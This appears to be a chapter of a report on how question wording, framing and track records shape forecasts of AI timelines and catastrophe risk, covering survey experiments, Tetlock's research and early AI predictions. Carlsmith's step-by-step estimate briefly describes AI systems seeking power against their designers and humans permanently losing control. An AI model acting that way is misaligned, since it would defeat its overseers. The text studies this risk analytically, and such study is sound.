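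The XPT used a version of the method, and participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. These participants may have had better judgement, or people whose own views are near the middle of a group may find the group easier to predict. The choice of panel also affects the answer, since a panel of worried AI researchers would reward different estimates of the same risk than a panel of sceptical superforecasters.

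## Experiments on how wording and scenarios change forecasts

Question wording is easier to study than framing because a researcher can randomly split a group in half and give each half a different version of a question. If the halves answer very differently, the wording is responsible. Some of these effects are so large that the same experts can seem to expect either rapid transformation or gradual change, depending on which version someone quotes.

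### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the biggest experiments of this kind as part of the surveys it has conducted since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers with recent papers at six leading AI venues. One main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

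Half of the respondents got a fixed-probabilities version, which asked how many years it would take for the chance of reaching this point to be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got a fixed-years version, which asked for the chance of reaching it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities version (about 2040) and after 34 years in the fixed-years version (about 2057).

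Asking about fixed years had also produced later forecast dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found the same pattern in a separate 2019 survey, which used a somewhat easier milestone: AI that does more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

Nobody has established why this happens, but part of the explanation could be that people who are unsure choose round numbers that look moderate. Someone might answer the fixed-years version with 10%, 30% and 60%, which implies even odds after about 40 years. The same person might answer the fixed-probabilities version with 10, 20 and 50 years, which implies even odds after 20 years.

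Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. Their combined even-odds date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. That shift is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two versions, but it is better evidence that researchers' expectations changed, because both surveys combined the same two versions. Even the fixed-years answer of 34 years was shorter than the 2022 survey's combined answer of 37. All these forecasts were made in 2023 or earlier.

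### All tasks or all occupations

Other respondents got a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions for both questions were to consider only whether automation was feasible and to ignore adoption. In all three surveys, the dates by which respondents saw a 50% chance of automation were decades apart for the two questions, even though machines that can do every task could presumably do every occupation.

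| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 figures come from 352 researchers, 21% of those the team contacted. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first results. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations, so small samples can't explain a gap this size.

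The two questions differed in several ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate, such as surgery, may have made full automation seem further away. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues also suggest that some people may have read the occupations question as being about adoption, despite the instruction not to.

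The adoption explanation matters most for comparing framings because the transformative and gradual camps disagree about how long employers will take to use AI once it is capable. If this explanation is right, the word "occupations" leads people to forecast how quickly employers will use AI instead of what it will be able to do, so a survey that mentions jobs would produce later dates even if its respondents had no settled view about adoption.

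The 2025 journal version of the same paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, adds a rough check based on how much of the distance to human-level performance researchers said their own area had covered since they joined it. Projecting the rest at the same pace gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 years for all occupations. But an area of AI research can reach human level long before machines can do everything, so this is weak support for the earlier date.

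AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the dates for tasks far more widely than the later dates for occupations, so most readers have probably seen only the earlier ones. A writer who wanted to show that experts expect slow change could just as accurately cite the same survey's date for occupations, 2116.

### Three questions about extinction

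The AI Impacts surveys also varied the question about catastrophe. In 2023, each respondent got one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The general question was about the probability that future advances in AI would cause this. The control question was about the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The dated question was the general one with a 100-year limit.

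Grace and colleagues report that 47% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10% on the general question, 51% on the control question and 41% on the dated one. These differences are small compared with the gaps in dates. But loss of control is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so the control question should have received lower answers than the general one. Instead, its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Random variation could account for the four-point difference in shares, and people tend to round to 5% or 10%, which exaggerates the difference in medians.

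Some wording changes make no difference. For instance, when Grace and colleagues added an example about bias to their definition of AI safety research, respondents were no more or less keen to prioritise the research.

### From 2% to one in 30 million

All three extinction questions required a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute tried another answer format in a survey of the public that accompanied its 2022 tournament, the XPT. The institute first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to what the tournament's forecasters gave.

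The researchers then resurveyed people from the same sample, first showing them a list of ten events and their probabilities. A coin landing tails was 1 in 2, dying from lightning was 1 in 300,000, and a random newborn becoming US president was 1 in 10 million. This time respondents gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before.

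Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the result in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He thinks many people don't distinguish well between 2% and 1 in 300,000 when they want to say something is unlikely. His example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a journalist that she was an optimist and put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 15%.

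The list of examples may have given people a scale they had lacked, or they may have inferred from it what sort of answer the researchers expected. In a follow-up, the institute removed the smallest probabilities from the list, and several respondents chose the smallest one left. Karger points out that these people could be badly calibrated or could be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answer depends mostly on the smallest probability listed.

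The design also can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the format. People usually see percentages used for events with a fair chance of happening, such as election results, and long odds used for lotteries, so "1 in X" might suggest a tiny number even without examples. Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning people to percentages or odds, with or without very small examples. Random assignment would also rule out the possibility that people changed their answers because they were asked the same question twice.

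Nobody knows how far the result applies to experts or superforecasters. When Karger gave the interview, in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on either group. One member of its staff expected a smaller effect, since most experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still be large. If a change of format lowered experts' forecasts by a factor of only 100, a median of 3% would become 0.03%.

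### Which answer is closer to the truth?

The experiment can't show whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is the better estimate, because nobody knows the true risk. The smaller estimate would score better on the Brier score if the true risk were below 1%, but on the log score only if it were below about 0.15%, or 1 in 660. The median superforecaster in the XPT gave 0.38%. If that figure were correct, the smaller estimate would do better on the Brier score and the 2% estimate would do better on the log score.

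Neither format can be assumed to be right, either. Percentages may push estimates up, because 1% is the smallest whole percentage above zero, and long lists of rare events may push them down. The number that best describes someone's belief could be anywhere between the two formats' estimates, and some people may have no stable number in mind, only a sense that the event is unlikely.

Researchers can test the same formats on rare events with known frequencies. Rodriguez and Harris include Karger's example of asking people for the chance that an American dies from a bee sting, then comparing the answers with death statistics. Pavel Atanasov, one of the institute's collaborators, was leading a larger experiment of this kind. Early results from a few hundred participants showed that some formats produced more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. The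 most accurate format might still do less well on extinction, because deaths from bee stings happen every year and people can draw on cases they have heard of.

### Listing the parts of an event

The way a question divides up the possibilities also affects the answer. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that a description gets more "support" when it brings more evidence to mind. If $s(A)$ is the support for one description and $s(B)$ the support for its alternative, the judged probability of $A$ is

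$$P(A) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

Naming the parts of $A$ reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. This raises $s(A)$, and therefore the judged probability, even though the event is the same.

Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. On average, students gave a 58% chance that a random death was from natural causes. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average estimates added up to 73%. Estimates for unnatural causes also rose, from 32% as a single category to 53% as the sum of accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

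Estimates of how Americans die can be checked, unlike estimates of extinction. Listing specific causes raised people's estimates of both natural and unnatural deaths. Because more than 90% of American deaths at the time were from natural causes, the first estimate became more accurate and the second less so. Listing helps when people have underestimated a category and hurts when they have overestimated it. Someone who lists engineered pandemics, rogue systems, AI-assisted wars and collapsing institutions will probably give a higher total for AI catastrophe than someone who considers it as a whole, but the increase doesn't show which total is more accurate.

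The same technique can favour any framing. A forecaster who lists chip shortages, lawsuits, unreliable products, cautious managers and new regulations will judge slow adoption more likely, while one who lists every field of research that AI might speed up will probably judge rapid transformation more likely.

The conjunction fallacy is a related error in which people judge a detailed event to be more likely than a less detailed event that includes it. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it on 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.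 The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the combination more believable even though it could not be more likely.

*AI 2027* connects a series of events into a detailed story, and readers may find the whole story more convincing than they would find its last step alone. A detailed story of companies struggling for decades to reorganise around AI could be just as persuasive. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to read such scenarios and then scored their forecasts.

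Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research led to the idea of superforecasters, describes a similar exercise in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked political experts to imagine many possible futures for countries such as Canada, where the main question was whether Quebec would secede. The experts raised the probability of each outcome as they considered ways it could happen, but didn't lower the others enough to compensate, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over one. The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better, were more prone to this than those who relied on one big idea, and the exercise made their forecasts less accurate. Imagining many futures may still help people prepare for surprises, but they then need to adjust their probabilities to add up to one.

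### Six steps to a catastrophe

Splitting an event into steps that must all happen usually has the opposite effect from listing routes. If a catastrophe requires six steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

Each step looks likely, and yet the catastrophe has only about a one-in-four chance. If there are instead six independent routes to catastrophe and each has only a 5% chance, the chance that at least one leads there is

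$$1-0.95^6 \approx 0.26$$

In this case each route looks unlikely, and the total is the same. A consistent forecaster should reach the same answer whichever way she divides the problem, but someone who gives each step a middling probability and each route a small but noticeable one can reach almost any total by changing how many steps or routes she lists.

The result also depends on which outcome the forecaster splits into steps. Multiplying the steps' probabilities makes catastrophe look unlikely only if catastrophe requires every step. If a safe future instead requires six things to go right, such as solving technical problems, persuading rival companies to be careful and keeping dangerous systems out of the wrong hands, then at 80% each, the chance of safety is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. Nate Soares argued similarly in a 2022 essay that many separate failures could each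 lead to disaster.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known step-by-step estimate in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated how likely it was that AI systems seeking power against their designers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
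| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build safe versions than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% |
| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Small changes in the individual numbers together change it a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives about 12%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

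Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the main objection to estimates that multiply the probabilities of many steps the "multiple-stage fallacy". He says that people who make these estimates make one or more of three mistakes. They may not raise the probabilities of later steps enough after assuming that the earlier ones have happened. They may be reluctant to give any step 95% or 99%, even when that is justified. And they may leave out routes to the outcome that skip some of the steps.

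Failing to raise the probabilities of later steps, given that earlier ones have happened, can make a forecast far too low. Suppose six steps each have an 80% chance but share one cause, so that either all of them happen or none do. The chance of the outcome is then 80%, but multiplying as if the steps were independent gives 26%. In a milder case, where the first step has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the outcome is 62%.

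Yudkowsky's example is a forecast that Nate Silver made in August 2015, which described six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about even odds at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall. Trump won. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so the result alone can't prove Silver's estimate wrong. But a candidate who has survived four stages is clearly stronger than he seemed at the start, so even odds at the last two were too low. Silver later wrote that he had been acting like a pundit and should have built a proper statistical model.

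The objection describes real mistakes but doesn't show that Carlsmith made them. He defined each probability as conditional on the earlier steps and set one of them at 95%. Having many steps is also not enough reason to reject an estimate, since some outcomes require several things to happen. Critics have to say which step's probability is too low or which route to the outcome is missing, and this is easier with Carlsmith's format than with a bare estimate of 5%.

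Reviewers who all used this format, giving their own numbers for Carlsmith's steps, still reached totals ranging from far below 1% to more than 70%. Their views of AI evidently mattered much more than the format. A forecaster can check her own estimate by splitting the catastrophe into steps, splitting the safe outcome into steps and making a direct estimate. If the three results disagree, at least one contains a mistake.

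### A question with no "none of these"

In November 2025 critics found several of these problems in a single question from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of AI experts. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI abilities by the end of 2030 and asked which description would best match reality. Even the slow scenario included AI systems that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes.

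Critics complained that none of the three options fit the view of someone who expected almost no progress. Calling the least ambitious option "slow" might also persuade respondents that anything less was unreasonable. These concerns are reasonable because people who divide probability among listed options tend to start from an even split and adjust too little, which psychologists call partition dependence. A fourth option for near-stagnation would probably have drawn some probability away from the other three.

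A member of the research team replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less than the slow scenario could still choose it. The team had tried a version that also described current abilities, but was wary of making a long question longer. Some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Progress since then, especially in software, has weakened the claim that this scenario was too ambitious. But the missing option would be a flaw at any pace of progress, because researchers can't distinguish respondents who expected the slow scenario from those who expected less.

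A second complaint was more serious. The question had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. A forecast of other people's opinions can differ a good deal from a forecast of AI progress itself.

Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

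$$0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 26\%$$

The institute scored answers by squared error, so 26% is her best answer. If she gives the single most likely result instead, she will answer 10%, and if she misreads the question as being about the world, she will answer 20%. A reader can't infer her beliefs from any of these answers without knowing how she understood the question. One respondent, a superforecaster, said he had misread the question as being about the world.

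The institute chose the unusual wording because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came closest, and a count of panellists' choices gives researchers a definite result to score forecasts against. Reciprocal scoring relies on a similar idea. After the criticism, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The critics suggested that future surveys ask two questions, one about each respondent's own probabilities and one about the panel's choices. This would make the survey longer, but it would measure respondents' beliefs and still include a question that researchers can score.

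### Headlines about extinction

Changing what people read before they answer comes closer to changing their framing than changing the question does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, did this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in PNAS in 2025. They wanted to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, so they randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms (such as bias), or its benefits.

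The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, which assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. It is weaker evidence about governments and newspapers, which have limited time and space. A few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of public argument.

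Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, so their results can't show whether any of the headlines improved people's forecasts. Someone can become more worried about a risk without changing her estimate of its probability, for example after thinking harder about how bad it would be.

### Experiments that nobody has scored

Researchers have scored very few of these experiments against outcomes. Tetlock's exercise is an exception, and the students' estimates of causes of death can be checked against public records. On AI, the evidence shows that wording changes forecasts but seldom shows which wording makes them more accurate.

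In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI and 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to building a payment website. They got around 250 answers for each narrower task, and respondents expected all but a few of these tasks to be feasible within ten years. Because the survey randomly assigned the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions of the questions, researchers can compare their accuracy as the outcomes become known.

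The result would need careful interpretation. The fixed-probabilities version gives earlier dates, so it will tend to be more accurate if AI progresses faster than researchers expected and less accurate if progress is slower. The 39 tasks also depend on the same general rate of progress, which makes them much less informative than 39 unrelated tasks. A better test would use questions from many fields, including some where change came late or never came. It would randomly assign people both a question format and a text that presents AI as a catastrophe, a transformation or a gradual change.

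## What older records of expert and AI predictions show

Researchers can score many older forecasts because the outcomes are now known. One of the largest collections comes from Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. Tetlock also measured whether the experts expected abundance or collapse for humanity, so his study is the closest older parallel to a comparison of framings.

### Political experts with one big idea

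Tetlock began collecting forecasts in the mid-1980s and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. He collected 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, according to the summary of his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007). WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives a figure of more than 82,000, which probably counts the separate probabilities within each forecast. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes the experts as economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. A typical question was whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same.

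The experts barely beat someone who knows nothing and gives each of three possible outcomes a 33% chance, though they did beat Berkeley undergraduates, as Collins notes in *Expert Political judgment*. In an interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that when the experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. Education, experience and access to classified information made no significant difference, and famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones.

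Style of thinking made the most difference. Experts who draw on many ideas, whom Tetlock calls "foxes", did better than "hedgehogs", who have one big idea. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists scores on Tetlock's main measure of accuracy, where higher is better.

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best statistical models | 0.070 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's past | 0.035 |
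| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.000 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

Tetlock called experts who expected abundance "boomsters" and those who expected collapse "doomsters". The summary of the 2007 talk reports that optimists were no more or less accurate than pessimists, while *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* mentions a weak but statistically significant relationship between accuracy and where an expert fell between the two. Moderates did somewhat better than people at either extreme. Extreme political views hardly affected the foxes' accuracy, but hedgehogs with extreme views did far worse than moderate hedgehogs.

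The hedgehogs' main mistake was to predict too much change. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, extreme optimists overestimated the chance of change for the better, and extreme pessimists the chance of change for the worse. Hedgehogs did get some unlikely events right, such as the civil war in Yugoslavia and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. But they also predicted a global depression and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, and Tetlock found that no reasonable bonus for bold successes would make up for the failures.

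These results are better evidence against relying confidently on any single framing than against a particular one. They may seem to count most against the catastrophic and transformative framings, since both predict great change, but someone who assumes every new technology will follow the path of electricity is also relying on one big idea.

Tetlock's findings also come from politics, where the status quo often lasts, so forecasters who expect little change are usually close. Extrapolation beat even the foxes in his study, and extrapolating AI test scores and spending would have meant forecasting rapid change. Foxes' preference for modest change might therefore make them less accurate on some AI questions.

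Willingness to change one's mind is more likely to carry over. LeCompte reports that foxes whose forecasts failed moved their views 59% as far as Bayes' theorem required, while hedgehogs moved 19% as far. Hedgehogs were also more likely to make excuses, such as that they had been wrong only about the date. People often say this about AI timelines. It can be true, but it's only a good defense if the forecaster said in advance how late the event could be before she would give up the theory.

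### What the founders of AI expected

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky are the usual examples of AI experts who expected far too much. In 1957 Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and write music that critics valued. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 30 years after his deadline.

In 1960, Simon made his best-known forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI safety research, points out that people usually quote this without its context. Simon expected humans to keep their economic advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, unstructured problems or face-to-face service. His employment forecast was therefore much less extreme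 than the quotation suggests, although he was still wrong about what machines could do by 1980. In today's terms, he predicted a transformation in what machines could do but a more gradual change in employment.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation, which was too early. Writers also often quote him as telling *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", so the 1967 forecast is much better evidence of what he believed.

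I. J. Good, a mathematician and codebreaker, took more care to express uncertainty. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if it came within a century, would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. This put its arrival between about 1972 and 1989. He expected people to use the machine to design a better one, which would set off an "explosion" of progress. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 his guess was 1994, plus or minus ten years. Between 1959 and 1970 his central date moved about 15 years later, and even the latest dates in his ranges were too early.

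Good's intelligence explosion is an early version of the idea behind the sharp speedup in *AI 2027*. His missed dates are evidence about how well he could predict when an ultraintelligent machine would exist, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards, because nobody built one in time to test that.

### Was the whole field overconfident?

Muehlhauser concludes that the early hype about AI was real but that people commonly exaggerate it. The hype was strongest from 1956 to about 1973. Even then, most publications in the field included no forecast of human-level AI, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about the subject.

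Some well-informed people doubted the optimists at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a different type of computer, in which components worked in groups and no single one had a simple function. In 1963 he said that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At the 1961 discussion, John McCarthy, who had helped found the field, tried to persuade John Pierce of Bell Labs that his picture of computing was too static, but Pierce replied that he was not at all converted.

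The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a longer critique in 1965. Muehlhauser had expected a weak argument but found that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. But even a correct criticism of those methods doesn't show how soon someone will find better ones.

Muehlhauser also thinks he might well have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study spent mostly talking to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He made these guesses knowing what happened over the next 50 years, and he admits that he can't be sure.

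The earliest known survey more strongly supports his view that the optimists didn't speak for everyone. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. About three-quarters therefore avoided the period's famous error of expecting human-level AI within 20 years.

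Michie also asked about the risk of a catastrophe in which intelligent machines eventually take over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote his summary of the answers in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. About half of those who replied called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Experts were already divided over the danger when few of them thought it was close. Nobody can score their answers for accuracy because the question had no date or probabilities.

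After 1973 the field became much more cautious. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Muehlhauser mentions only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. By 2006 the caution was extreme in some places. At a conference marking 50 years of AI research, 123 participants answered a question about when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and another fifty chose "never".

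### Always about twenty years away

Individual quotations are easy to cherry-pick, so researchers tried to collect as many predictions as they could. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, including 95 timelines for human-level AI. Two researchers working for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built the database by searching the literature.

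The predictors phrased their forecasts in many ways, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single date. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the stated year if someone gave a year with a 50% probability. He made no adjustment for people who had predicted AI slightly below or above human level. The resulting dates are easy to compare but don't show how uncertain each person was. For example, "within 100 years" could become a prediction of 50 years, although the speaker may only have meant that AI would arrive at some point in those 100 years.

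Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions of AI's arrival clustered about 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when people made them. Of the predictions they classed as expert, 21 of 62 (34%) were 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of 33 (39%) of those they classed as non-expert. They found little support for the popular joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

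The clustering suggests that many people picked a number of years that felt right instead of calculating a date. Twenty years is soon enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that the forecaster won't soon be proved wrong. But a forecast that has often failed can still be right eventually. If human-level AI arrived in 2035, a 20-year forecast made in 1965 would have been 50 years too early, while the same forecast made in 2015 would have been exactly right.

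Armstrong and Sotala also compared the cluster with 15 predictions that had already failed and found a similar pattern. This is weak evidence that the remaining predictions will fail, because there were no successful ones to compare them with. If human-level AI hasn't arrived, every expired timeline is a failure, whatever method produced it.

### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' timelines looked just like everyone else's, rested on a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts reports that the column they thought showed whether a person was an expert almost certainly recorded how that person had reached the prediction, and Armstrong and Sotala agree.

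The column was labelled "expert authority", which seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who used a model or a detailed argument went into the other group. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and Good both appeared in both groups. The journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article counted as an expert, but Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, didn't.

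Armstrong then produced new figures by occupation, shown in the first two columns below. The last column comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* and covers only predictions made since 2000. "AGI researchers" are people who work directly on general AI.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
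| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ, although the medians for futurists and others each come from only six people. These differences don't show which group is more accurate. AGI researchers may expect early dates because they know the subject better, or people who expect early dates may be more likely to become AGI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds the pattern that selection bias would produce but says that expertise could also explain it.

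AI Impacts also cleaned the data, cutting the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, surveys that the original compilers had entered as single predictions, and statements that weren't about general AI. Six predictions from before 1980 still stood out because they were all below the overall median of 30 years ahead. If each had an even chance of falling on either side, all six would fall below it only 1.6% of the time. Predictions from before and after 2000 were otherwise spread over similar distances, which supports the idea that the predicted date keeps moving later as time passes.

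People who made public statements also gave earlier dates than people of similar backgrounds who answered surveys. The gap was about a decade, though it appeared in only around half of the comparisons. People with exciting forecasts have more reason to publish them, so a history based on famous quotations will make experts as a group seem more optimistic than they were.

### Grading futurists

Kurzweil made many predictions besides his timeline for human-level AI, so his record should be easier to score. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the forecasts from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* among its five case studies. Kurzweil considered 86% of his predictions for 2009 correct, but volunteers recruited by Armstrong judged fewer than half of them true or weakly true.

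Graders can disagree this much because general predictions are often open to interpretation. If a futurist predicts that people will commonly dictate text to computers, a generous grader may count it as correct once good dictation software is on sale, while a strict one may wait until most people use it. The transformative and gradual framings also differ over whether to focus on what AI can do or how widely people use it, so a grader's own framing could easily affect the score. It would help to have clear rules for what counts as success and several graders who don't know who made the prediction.

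The Extropians, who discussed radical technological change on a 1990s mailing list, held an early form of the transformative framing. Muehlhauser attributes 18 of the AI forecasts in the MIRI collection to futurists from that list and a related one, or to people in regular contact with them. One of these forecasters was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading advocate of the catastrophic framing. Because these forecasters discussed the subject so much with one another, their forecasts are much less informative than 18 independent ones.

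Most of these forecasts can't be scored yet. In the AI Impacts data, eight futurists' predictions from before 2000 had a median date of 2031, while seven AI researchers' predictions from the same period had a median of 1988. The researchers mostly made theirs much earlier, so the difference doesn't show that futurists had better judgement. But a date around 2031 could still turn out to be close, so the Extropians' enthusiasm is not in itself evidence that they were wrong.

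### The error changes direction

Failures like Simon's gave people reason to suspect that any bold AI forecast put progress too early. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform where skilled forecasters compete for money. He asked them to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. Of the other two, one tested whether AI could recognize actions in videos, and the other whether it could recognize images altered to fool it.

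The best MATH score was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by mid-2022. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that it reached 50.3%. The score rose by 43.4 points instead of the expected 5.8, a pace ratio of about 7.5. On MMLU, they forecast 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on video but slower than expected on altered images.

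The timing of the MATH result involved some luck. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the day the question closed, and the previous record was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The same forecasters' prediction for 2025 would still have been too low, however. They expected a little over 50%, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly optimistic, and Minerva essentially reached that level three years early.

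The forecasting platform was partly to blame, because it limited how wide a range people could enter. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought it 90% likely that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no such limit. For 2026, they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%.

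A reader of Steinhardt's article suggested looking at how scores on other new benchmarks had risen. On one language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That reference class would have justified a much wider forecast range for MATH, although the reader chose the example after seeing the result.

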